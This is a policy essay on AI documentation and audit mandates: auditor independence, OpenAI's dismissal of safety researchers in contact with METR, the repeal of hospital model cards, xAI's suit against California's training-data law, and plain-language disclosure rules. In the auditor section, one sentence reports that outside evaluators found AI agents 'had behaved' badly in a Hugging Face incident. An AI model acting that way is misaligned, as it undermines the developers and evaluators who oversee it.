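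### Finding auditors who are independent

The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), expects that the Illinois requirements will leave developers with few qualified auditors to choose from at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. The firm suggests that companies in related fields, such as cybersecurity auditing, could acquire the expertise by 2028. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors, so that no single organization needs every skill.

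The shortage also makes it harder for auditors to be independent, because the same small group of people moves among companies, research groups and government. The Carnegie report lists its contributors' new jobs. Cuéllar, who co-led the California working group, is now at Anthropic. One adviser has joined OpenAI, and one writer has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential filings. These moves don't show that anyone's judgment is biased, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be gentle with it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in either direction.

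Money creates a similar pressure. Illinois bans payments that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses its auditor each year and could replace one whose report it disliked. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that depend less on the companies they audit. They also want a nonprofit to oversee the auditors, modeled on the board that supervises the accountants of US public companies. The nonprofit could revoke the accreditation of auditors who did poor work, and the government would approve its standards. Accreditation would also address part of TechNet's objection by giving auditors common rules to apply.

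Voluntary evaluations give developers even more control. Companies usually grant access under private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers, and whether its results are published. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may not be invited back.

Outside evaluators often have little time, too. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examine its internal records. Their report in late August showed how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved, but they called their investigation "brief". On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Evaluators who work inside a company for months have time to follow up on what they find, but they also depend more on its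 employees, who have to explain the records and decide what they may share.

### The dispute over contact with METR

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case. On October 8, the three made public a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership.

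Korbak, Balesni and Wang said they were given different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, and gave no details of what he had said or when. He added that talking to METR was his job, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang said she was told the problem was her access to an executive's email, which she had needed for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove.

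OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

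In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside ones. In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, largely sided with the researchers, citing OpenAI's record with earlier departures, but acknowledged that the company might have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining itself.

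The public evidence isn't enough to determine who is right. OpenAI hasn't published the policies it says the three broke or described what they did, and the researchers' accounts of their exit meetings are uncorroborated. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its employees now know that contact with an evaluator came up in at least two dismissals, and they don't know what contact is allowed. An employee might therefore answer an evaluator's questions as briefly as possible.

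The Illinois law wouldn't clearly prevent this. It guarantees an auditor access to materials but doesn't mention staff interviews, which Brundage and colleagues include at every assurance level. Its whistleblower rules protect reports to the state and other authorities, which may not include METR, a private nonprofit. The three researchers asked OpenAI for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A regulator could require such rules in every audit contract, including which employees the auditor may question and what those employees may share.

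## The case against broad documentation mandates

Requirements for clear writing, checklists and audits all cost money, and they help only if somebody uses the results. Skeptics doubt that enough people would. They include scholars who study disclosure laws in general, as well as AI companies, their investors and their lobbyists. The companies, investors and lobbyists have an obvious interest in lighter rules but may still be right about some of the costs.

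### Why people ignore disclosures

In their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make a general case against mandated disclosure, arguing that it fails so often that lawmakers should stop relying on it. Mandated disclosure laws require a well-informed party, such as a lender or a surgeon, to give information to someone facing an unfamiliar decision.

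For a disclosure to work, lawmakers have to choose the right facts, the company has to present them usefully, and the reader has to notice, understand and act on them. Readers have good reasons to give up. Many people dislike making complicated decisions and would rather ask someone they trust. A patient who does try to read a consent form may find it too long to absorb, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the overload problem. They also describe an accumulation problem. The same patient receives privacy notices, loan terms and software licenses and can't study them all, so each new mandate takes attention away from the existing ones.

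Critics of mandatory disclosure don't expect plain writing to make it work. A mortgage is complicated, so a short description leaves out things that matter, and a reader without the background may not understand even that. They think lawmakers keep passing disclosure rules because the rules cost the government little and look like action. An unread document can even leave people worse off, because the company can say it warned them.

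This argument seems to apply easily to system cards. Even the LessWrong reviewer who regularly reads them skipped parts of the 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A customer who did read the pages on biological weapons would have little use for the information, because the danger is mostly to other people. Unlike a mortgage borrower comparing interest rates, someone who wants help with a spreadsheet gains nothing by switching to a model that is worse at virology.

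The best reply is that a system card doesn't need many readers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider were writing about information for ordinary people making personal decisions. The risk sections of a card can be effective if a few dozen specialists read them and publicize what they find, as Mowshowitz does in his reviews. The Attorney General can also compare a published statement with the facts. The critique is therefore much stronger against a short summary for the general public than against the technical text behind it.

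### Model cards in hospital software

US health officials recently decided to abolish a documentation mandate for AI because they judged that it had failed in much this way. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies software for electronic health records. Health care providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments. In December 2023, ONC issued a rule that added algorithm transparency to the certification requirements, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS ONC Finalizes Rule with New Requirements for Use of AI* (2023).

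Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give its users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the repeal, these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance, and how the developer validated it and will maintain it. People in the field call this a model card, and it is much closer to the template that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018 than SB 53's transparency report is.

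On December 29, 2025, ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office then called itself, proposed dropping the requirement. Software developers had told the office that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. The office added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened any of it. It also found no sign of the savings predicted in its original rule, which had said that better-informed hospitals would choose more accurate tools and that this could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis detection alone.

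The office also thought the requirement was unfair, because companies selling similar tools outside the certification program didn't have to meet it. And it cited a January 2025 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to review rules that might hold back American AI.

The evidence of failure was thin. The requirement had been in force for less than a year, and the office described a lack of public evidence but reported no survey of its own. The complaint about clinicians' time came from the companies that bore the cost. But the office had promised large benefits when it created the rule, so it was reasonable to ask whether they had appeared.

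The office received more than 6,400 comments on the wider proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, and the American Hospital Association asked it to keep the model cards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, also objected in a March 2026 letter. He cited a 2019 study that found racial bias in a widely used hospital algorithm, and argued that hospitals would find it harder to obey anti-discrimination laws without the cards. HealthLeaders' *The Feds Want to Rollback AI Transparency Rules* (2026) quotes him calling the requirement "one of the most significant guardrails currently in place on a federal level".

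Nonalgorithmic has the best answer to the claim that nobody reads the cards. It argues that they were mainly for the hospital committees that decide which tools to buy and later want to compare a tool's performance with what the seller promised, rather than for clinicians on a night shift. The office had partly anticipated this reply, since it mentioned administrators and said it had been wrong to assume that the information would help organizations choose tools. But it had no more data on purchasing committees than on doctors.

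ONC published the final rule on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on December 28. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC removed 14 of the program's 60 requirements instead of the 34 it originally planned. ONC still removed every model-card duty and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

ONC estimated that its HTI-5 rule would save $1.55 billion in compliance costs, which is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever at a 7% discount rate (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The estimate covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

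Hospitals and clinicians complained that they would now have to vet AI tools themselves. ONC's general answer to complaints about shifted costs was that customers probably already pay for the removed features in the price of the software. It didn't expect prices to fall, because it assumed developers would invest the savings. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) adds that ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

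Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts. A large hospital could probably insist on this, and so could a bank or a government department buying access to a frontier model. Contracts wouldn't work for catastrophic risk, because the people a misused model might harm have no contract with its developer.

The commentary also describes a case where checking revealed more than a label would have. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and it pays the vendors partly from the savings on denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians' review, so the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI hadn't. The public learned this from government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through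 a lawsuit. A skeptic could fairly conclude that officials should spend less effort collecting descriptions of AI tools and more on measuring what the tools do.

### The cost to small developers

In *AI Model Facts*, Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that documentation mandates are harder on small companies than on large ones. His firm invests in start-ups and would gain if their costs were lower. Most of the expense, he says, comes from avoiding mistakes. When a law penalizes inaccurate or incomplete disclosures, a company needs staff to collect the facts and lawyers to check them. A big platform may have thousands of lawyers, while a start-up may have none. Different rules in each state would make this worse, and the market would probably end up with fewer companies.

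SB 53 avoids much of this problem. Its computing threshold excludes nearly all start-ups, and its heavier duties and penalties apply only to large developers. Perault wrote while states were still considering their bills, and three of those states have since passed nearly identical laws.

His argument is stronger against AB 2013, California's separate law on training data. According to Mondaq, it covers any company that develops or substantially modifies a generative AI system available to Californians, whether the system is free or paid. A five-person company that fine-tunes someone else's model could therefore have to describe its training data.

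### AI Model Facts

Perault accepts that some disclosure could help users. He proposes that developers of base models, the general models that other companies build on, publish a short fact sheet with each release. The table compares the fact sheet's six items with what SB 53 requires of every frontier developer.

| Item | Why a user might want it | Does SB 53 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cutoff date | A model whose data end in April 2025 won't know who won that June's NBA Finals | No |
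| Release date | Shows whether a model is newer than its rivals or than the developer's other models | Yes |
| Supported languages | Suggests which languages will get the most accurate answers | Yes |
| Location of headquarters | Some people prefer a model from their own country or one closer to their culture | No, though it requires a website and contact details |
| Links to the terms of service | Explains how the product works, with content and privacy policies where relevant | Partly, through general restrictions on use |
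| Scores on standard benchmarks | Allows comparisons between models | No |

A developer would have to update the sheet if it knew something important had changed or was wrong. The government would set a basic, consumer-friendly format but leave companies some freedom in presentation. Start-ups that adapt another company's model wouldn't have to describe how the original developer trained it. Perault compares the scheme to internet domain name registration, which requires a few basic facts about the owner.

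The proposal is easy to enforce, and outsiders could check nearly everything on the sheet. It includes a few items that SB 53 lacks. But it omits information about a model's intended uses, dangerous abilities, safeguards and outside testing, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might have the same sheet as one that couldn't. Companies could still publish system cards voluntarily, as they did before 2026.

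The benchmark item is also difficult to apply. Perault would require a score only where a test is so well established that reporting it is neither controversial nor burdensome. But even a familiar name like MATH can refer to several different tests, as Ghosh and colleagues found. A useful score would need some of the details that STREAM lists, which would make the sheet longer.

By Ben-Shahar and Schneider's reasoning, a short sheet would reduce overload but still add to the many disclosures people already receive. Perault's items at least concern choices ordinary users make, such as which model to ask about recent news.

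### Compelled speech

Perault also argues that broader mandates may violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually allow laws that require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information, as long as the requirement isn't unduly burdensome. He cites two cases in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked state disclosure rules. One rule required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and the other required social media companies to report on their content moderation. In his view, a law that makes AI developers predict future safety risks likewise forces them to express opinions on disputed questions.

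This is a serious objection to SB 53's risk summaries, because deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold involves judgment. California could reply that the law requires each company to report assessments it made under its own rules, and that whether Anthropic carried out an assessment and what it concluded are facts. That reply works less well for the framework, since the law requires large developers to describe an approach to catastrophic risk even if they don't think the risk is real.

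### Trade secrets and xAI's lawsuit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought a constitutional challenge to AB 2013. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to systems that companies have released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used, including:

- their sources or owners, and how they serve the system's purpose;
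- roughly how much data they contain, and of what types;
- whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they include personal information or synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated;
- how the developer cleaned or processed them, and why.

Mondaq lists exemptions for security, aviation and national defense, but none for trade secrets. The law doesn't require a searchable list of works. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its chatbot Grok on a particular drawing. The summary might name a dataset and when xAI collected it, and the illustrator would have to search from there.

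xAI sued on December 29, 2025, making three claims. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, that it compels speech, and that it is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose. In January the company asked the court to suspend the law during the case. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), it said enforcement would "gut the AI industry".

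Judge Jesus Bernal refused in early March to block California's AI training data law. He accepted that xAI could sue, since the state hadn't ruled out enforcing the law against it, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains. But to win on its first claim, xAI had to show that the information in question was a trade secret, and the judge found its argument too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals".

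The ruling was narrow. Judge Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but a company that wants a court to suspend a law before trial must usually show that it is likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* also points out that the court didn't hold the law constitutional.

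xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in a filing that Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, describes. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supported California on the speech claim. Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

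At the November 18 hearing, the Ninth Circuit judges seemed skeptical of xAI's case. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that they mentioned the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Those decisions weaken Perault's reading of the two earlier cases. Popular AI found no ruling as of November 28. A win for California would leave the law in force while the case continues, but it wouldn't settle SB 53's legal position, because a dataset's source is much closer to a plain fact than an estimate of catastrophic risk is.

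The best answer to the trade-secret complaint is that a high-level summary need not reveal much. Anthropic's September card described its training data as "a proprietary mix" of a few broad types, which would help neither a rival nor an illustrator. xAI's complaint would be stronger if California demanded enough detail to help the illustrator.

Developers also fear lawsuits. Mondaq warns that admitting to using copyrighted training data could alert the owners and suggest that the company knew what it was using. Perault suspects that some of these proposals are meant to influence pending copyright cases. Copyright owners would probably see being alerted as a reason to have the law, and a company's wish to avoid being sued doesn't justify withholding the facts from people who may have a valid claim.

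### Security and early standards

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, raised related objections to NIST's plan for a voluntary documentation standard. In the Chamber's comments, Richards (2025) praised the plan's separate treatment of different audiences, its exceptions for sensitive information and its flexible model template. But he wanted NIST to use less prescriptive language and to omit a model's algorithm types, number of parameters and hyperparameters (the settings developers choose for training).

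Richards warned that too much openness could help attackers and expose users' personal information, and that detailed descriptions of training data might breach companies' licensing contracts. He gave no example of an attack that knowing a model's size would make easier. The worry about contracts is more practical, at least for agreements that companies signed before anyone proposed a disclosure rule. NIST's July 2026 draft addressed many of these concerns by requiring only a model's identifying details.

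Security is a stronger argument against publishing the details of tests for dangerous abilities. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies redact sensitive details as well as trade secrets, but a company could also use redactions to hide something embarrassing.

Companies also worry that a law will fix a standard before researchers know what to measure. Even ONC, which had written such standards for hospital software, acknowledged that long lists of requirements can quickly become outdated, and frontier AI changes faster than hospital software. If a legislature had required every developer to report results on Anthropic's DNA-fragment test, Anthropic would now have to publish a score it no longer trusts.

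This is a good reason not to name particular tests in a statute, and SB 53 doesn't name any. Details such as the number of questions, the model version and who was in the human comparison group will matter whichever tests replace the current ones, so a law could require their disclosure without holding back the science. A regulator that can write rules, like New York's new office, could also revise the list each year.

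## Do plain-language mandates produce clearer documents that people use?

If Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right, a clear-writing duty will produce plenty of paperwork but few better-informed readers. The United States has had two such duties for long enough to compare the results. The Plain Writing Act has applied to federal agencies since 2011, and a plain-English rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, has applied to companies selling shares to the public since 1998. Agencies have found it easier to complete the paperwork than to write clearly. Companies wrote more plainly for a while, but the gains faded.

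### Missing reports

The yearly report should be one of the Act's easiest duties, since an agency only has to post a document on its own website. But Stabler (2023), in *The Clear and Concise Content Act of 2023*, reported that only about half the agencies had complied roughly two years after the Act took effect. By June 2023, only 8 of the 15 cabinet-level agencies had published their latest report.

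Stabler partly blames how Congress designed the duty. The Act doesn't specify what a report must contain, and nobody outside the agency has to read it. Congress left it to the public to know about the law, recognize bad writing and complain.

A replacement bill would have required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set measures of compliance and report the results to Congress every year, and agencies to test their own documents routinely. The Senate passed one version unanimously in December 2022, but the House didn't act before the session ended. The next version reached the Senate's calendar in May 2023, the last action listed in ProPublica's *Clear and Concise Content Act of 2023* (2023).

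### Grades for paperwork and grades for writing

In 2012, the Center for Plain Language, a nonprofit, began grading federal agencies on their compliance with the Plain Writing Act. Its first report card covered only administrative steps, such as naming the person in charge, training staff, publishing a plan and linking to the plain-writing page from the agency's home page. Later report cards also graded the agencies' writing.

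Agencies soon got better at the administrative tasks. In the Center for Plain Language's *2014 Federal Plain Language Report Card*, 19 of 22 departments earned an A for compliance, up from 12 the year before. Some departments got F's for not submitting documents rather than for bad writing, according to Time's *Government Officials May Be Using Less Mumbo Jumbo*.

The table shows the later results for which the Center published clear overall findings.

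| Year | Compliance | Writing | What the writing judges read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Not graded | One agency got a C and the rest got a B or higher | Documents from each agency |
| 2021 | Two-thirds of 21 agencies got an A | Average of B- | Each agency's pages on the coronavirus and on requesting public records |
| 2022 | Nearly two-thirds of 21 agencies got an A | Average of C | Each agency's contact page and page on requesting public records |
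| 2024 | Not graded | Average of B- | Ten web pages about important services |

The Center for Plain Language's *2022 Federal Plain Language Report Card* was the last to grade both compliance and writing. It covered all 15 cabinet departments and six other agencies. Its compliance grades seem lenient given Stabler's count of missing reports, partly because the Center accepted any report from the previous two years.

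An agency can get a low grade for compliance and a high one for writing. The Small Business Administration (2022) acknowledged that it received an F for compliance in 2021, but its coronavirus page improved from a C to an A that year, according to the Center for Plain Language's *2021 Federal Plain Language Report Card*. The Social Security Administration got a C for compliance in 2012, then earned straight A's for compliance and A's or high B's for writing. An agency that cares about clear writing will probably also file its reports, but the grades give little reason to think that filing reports improves the writing.

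### What the grades can't show

In 2022, one judge graded all 21 agencies on compliance by checking whether each had a plain language officer and a contact, an up-to-date plain-writing page, a description of its training and a recent published report. An agency could earn an A without anyone reading a letter or form it had sent to the public.

Sixteen other judges graded the writing on two web pages per agency. They considered the audience, style, structure and design, including whether people could find, understand and act on what they needed. The judges first practiced on sample pages so they would apply the criteria consistently. Because some worked for federal agencies, the Center didn't let anyone review an agency they worked for or with, its chair told Government Executive (*The State of Government-Speak in 2022*, 2023).

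The judges' comments were specific enough for an editor to use. The Commerce Department's page on requesting public records, for example, opened with the internal structure of its records program and put the most basic information under a tab at the bottom. One judge rewrote a long sentence on that page as three short ones.

But these were the opinions of writing experts, and the Center didn't test whether ordinary readers could use the pages. In 2022, the Center stopped requiring agencies to submit information about their own testing with users, and it said this partly explained why the average grade for the public-records pages fell from C+ to C-. The overall fall from B- to C therefore doesn't show that agencies were writing worse.

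The B- in 2024 doesn't show a recovery either, because the Center for Plain Language graded different pages. Its *2024 Federal Plain Language Report Card* covered ten services, giving an A to the page on loan forgiveness for public servants and a D to the page on claiming disability benefits. In other years agencies had some say in the sample. For the Center's *2015 Report Card*, for example, each department chose one of the two documents it submitted.

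The software company VisibleThread scored many more pages by computer, using measures such as sentence length and passive verbs, and reached a gloomier conclusion. Route Fifty (2016) reported that federal websites scored worse for readability in 2016 than in 2011. The next index covered 100 pages from each of 30 agencies. In it, one sentence in four was longer than 20 words, the same share as in 2016 (Quartz, 2017).

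The Center, meanwhile, gave almost every agency a B or better in 2016. VisibleThread sells software for analyzing documents, and software can't measure whether a page answers the reader's question. But agencies may take more care over the few documents they expect the Center's judges to read. Neither set of scores can show what the Act achieved, because neither compares agencies with similar organizations that the Act didn't cover.

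Poor grades seem to have pushed some agencies to act. The Interior Department's compliance grade rose from an F to an A+ in the 2021 report card, and the Small Business Administration's rose from an F to a C the following year. Luck explains these gains less easily than gains in writing grades, because someone has to decide to post a report or name an officer. An agency with an unusually bad page one year is likely to get a better writing grade the next year anyway.

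The federal card has now ended. The Center for Plain Language's *Federal Report Card* archive lists no card for 2023, and in 2025 the organization started grading a different sector each year. Its *2025 Report Card* (2025) lists medical communications, such as bills and insurance letters, as the first sector. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security's 2025 Plain Language Compliance Report* (2025) still uses the federal card as a measure of the agency's success. A law that relied on public grades for system cards would need to pay someone to keep grading them.

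### Summaries that were harder to read than the full text

The closest federal parallel to a system card's summary is the executive summary of a regulation. When an agency proposes or issues a rule, it publishes a preamble explaining it, often at great length. In 2012, the OMB office that had issued the guidance on the Plain Writing Act told agencies to include "straightforward executive summaries" with long or complex rules.

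Farina, Newhart and Blake (2015), in *The Problem with Words*, studied rules from 2010 to 2014 to see whether the new guidance had helped. They used the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which is related to the Flesch reading-ease formula but gives scores as US school grades. The table shows the average scores after the guidance.

| Part of the document | Average grade level |
|---|---|
| Short abstract at the top | 18.7 |
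| Executive summary | 15.0 |
| Rest of the preamble | 13.7 |

A score of 15 corresponds to the third year of college, and 80% of US adults read below the tenth-grade level. The summaries were harder to read than the text they summarized, a difference equivalent to adding about three words to each sentence. The abstracts were even shorter and the hardest to read. Farina and colleagues concluded that rule writers use more complex sentences and more jargon when they compress their material.

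Practice didn't make the summaries much easier to read. Their readability scores had averaged 15.6 before the guidance and showed no trend over the two years after it. Agencies that had already been writing summaries wrote slightly harder ones than agencies new to the task. More than two-thirds of the rules officially designated "significant" had no executive summary.

These results may make the summaries look worse than they were. Half of them had fewer than about 600 words, and a reader might prefer 600 difficult words to the almost 26,000 in the preamble to a 2010 proposal on airline passengers' rights. The formula also penalizes long technical terms, although that matters less when the summary and the full text cover the same subject. Farina and colleagues didn't test either version with readers.

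Plain-language mandates for rules may have failed for several reasons. Lawyers, engineers and economists write like other members of their professions, and experts are bad at guessing what a beginner doesn't know. Rule writers also have many other duties, and no one sends a rule back because its summary is confusing. Some writers may not want more comments from the public.

Most of these reasons could apply at an AI company. The researchers who run the tests write for other researchers, often in the last days before a release. OpenAI's short overview of GPT-6 Astra used the phrase "Pareto improvement" without explaining it, and many of the federal summaries have the same fault. A word limit could make this worse by encouraging authors to pack more into each sentence, which is another reason to test summaries with readers.

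### A rule with a reviewer behind it

A company selling shares to the public for the first time must publish a prospectus, a document describing its business, finances and risks. Since October 1, 1998, the SEC has required companies to write the cover page, summary and risk factors in plain English. The rule asks for:

- short sentences;
- concrete, everyday words;
- the active voice;
- tables or bullet points for complex material, wherever possible;
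- no legal jargon or highly technical business terms;
- no multiple negatives.

The SEC discourages boilerplate, meaning stock wording copied from other companies' documents. Its handbook recommends personal pronouns and lists superfluous words to avoid. These instructions are easier to check than the Plain Writing Act's requirement that writing be "clear, concise, well-organized". SEC staff review draft prospectuses and can ask for changes, so a company has to satisfy a reviewer before it sells its shares.

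In *Regulating Substance Through Form* (2018), McClane analyzed 2,255 prospectuses for first-time share sales to measure how companies responded. A program counted how often each prospectus followed or broke the SEC's rules. McClane put the counts for each rule on the same scale, so that common faults such as long sentences wouldn't outweigh rare ones such as double negatives, and combined them into one score.

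The SEC's plain-language rules made prospectuses plainer, but the effect faded over time. Some of the SEC's other attempts to improve style had no effect, and one section that it targeted got worse. McClane thinks such rules are hard to enforce because style is partly a matter of opinion and regulators can't easily justify harsh penalties for clumsy writing.

Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Regulation and financial disclosure*, also found that the 1998 rule had an effect. They analyzed several kinds of company filing from 1994 to 2009, including prospectuses and annual reports. The rule didn't cover annual reports, but the SEC encouraged companies to write them plainly too. After the rule took effect, companies were more likely to improve the style of their annual reports before issuing new shares. Companies with better corporate governance were also more likely to comply with the rule.

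So companies wrote more clearly when they wanted something from their readers. An AI developer that wants a hospital or bank to buy its model has a similar reason to explain clearly what the model can do, but less reason to be clear about how the model might help someone build a weapon.

Clearer filings may also have reached more people. Tinbergen Institute's *Measuring Readability in Financial Text* (2010), a summary of a talk by Loughran, links more readable annual reports to more trading by small investors. McClane found that companies with poorer writing style tended to sell their shares for less than the market would pay, which often indicates that investors are unsure about a company. These are correlations, and a well-run company might both write better and attract more investors. McClane also found that following the rules didn't significantly raise legal fees or delay the sale, which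 weakens the argument that clear writing is a burden.

IR Impact's *Easy-to-read financial results lower reliance on outside sources, finds study* (2017) describes an experiment in which participants judged a company from its earnings announcement and could also look at analysts' comments. Participants with a harder-to-read announcement felt less comfortable evaluating the company, and the analysts influenced them more. Readers of an unclear system card may likewise depend on reviewers like Mowshowitz or on news reports, which is a problem if those sources are wrong.

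The rule did not keep prospectuses short. Their average length grew from just under 43,000 words in 2000 to more than 115,000 in 2015. Much of the text was boilerplate, which McClane measured by comparing each prospectus with recent ones from the same industry. A regulator could similarly compare each system card with the developer's previous one. Copied text isn't always a fault, because a test method may not have changed. But if a paragraph about a new model's risks is the same as last time, there is reason to ask whether anyone reassessed those risks.

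In *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, Loughran and McDonald also warn against judging financial writing by general readability formulas. They criticize the Fog Index, which penalizes long sentences and long words. The SEC had considered using it to find badly written filings. A measure based on the SEC's writing advice seemed to better capture how much investors learned from a filing.

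### Whether anyone uses AI documentation

Much less is known about the readers of AI documentation. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. They filled in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often, although a cautious user would probably need the last two most.

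Liang and colleagues then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and tracked weekly downloads. Adding a card was moderately associated with more downloads. This is early evidence that documentation affects which models people choose, but a download doesn't show that anyone read the card. A fuller page might make a model easier to find in a search or look better maintained. The study also can't show whether people used the models more safely, and its cards were much shorter than a frontier developer's system card.

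Bogucka and colleagues paid participants to read, Ghosh and colleagues asked people what they wanted from documentation, and US health officials reported no survey of users when they proposed abolishing hospital model cards. None of this shows how often regulators, customers or journalists consult frontier system cards, or whether the cards change their decisions.

Developers could easily help show whether people use system cards by publishing how many people open each card and which sections they visit. Regulators could compare these figures from one release to the next, though the figures would miss people who download the whole document.

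Some people may now learn a card's contents without reading it. In 2018, McClane predicted that software would eventually condense long disclosures so well that their style would hardly matter, though style rules would remain useful until such software was widely available. Anyone can give a chatbot a 319-page card and ask what the developer concluded about biological weapons. This makes length less of an obstacle, but a chatbot can't supply a baseline that the developer left out, and the company that wrote the card might also have made the chatbot.

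### What carries over to system cards

A tax letter is a good candidate for plain language because readers have to act on it, and the government can measure whether they do. Quartz reported that people paid an extra $2 million in a year after Washington State rewrote a letter about one of its taxes in 2003. Most readers of a system card's section on catastrophic risk don't have to act on it, so the developer has no similar result to measure and would have to ask readers questions about what they had read.

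Agencies also have little reason to want people to misunderstand a form, whereas a company may benefit from describing its product's dangers vaguely. A system card is more like a prospectus, because in both documents, a company that hopes to profit explains a complicated subject to specialists and amateurs. The SEC's experience with prospectuses is therefore probably a better guide to system cards than the results of the Plain Writing Act.

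Environmental reviews are another close parallel, since they also explain technical risks to the public. Federal rules have long required environmental impact statements to be in plain language the public can readily understand. Emerson and Blake (2017), in *Plain Language in Regulatory Drafting*, describe a 2004 case in which a federal appeals court ruled against the Bureau of Land Management because its review contained "scant information" about certain effects. The court held that an explanation specialists can follow may still be unacceptable if the public can't decipher it. Courts can't enforce the Plain Writing Act in this way. The case suggests that a clarity standard has more force when a law also requires the document to contain enough information.

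Plain writing is useful even for technical subjects. Schriver, in *Plain Language in the US Gains Momentum*, concludes from a growing body of research that it helps experts as well as novices, and considers testing with users the best way to judge a text. But Emerson and Blake interviewed staff at seven agencies and found that courts, regulated businesses and the general public each look for different things in the material that accompanies a regulation. That supports pairing a system card's technical text with a plain summary.

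Naming a responsible official doesn't seem to be enough. Most of the agencies that the Center graded in 2022 had a plain language officer and still averaged a C for writing. The Act doesn't let those officers block an unclear document, so we can't tell from its record whether a developer's officer with that power would do better. The SEC's staff come closest to having it, and the improvement in prospectuses suggests that it helps when someone can ask for a rewrite before publication.

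Deadlines work when somebody notices that a company or agency has missed one. Many agencies didn't post their yearly reports, and little happened to them. If a developer released a major model without a system card, people would notice the same day, so a deadline tied to release should be easier to enforce than a yearly one.

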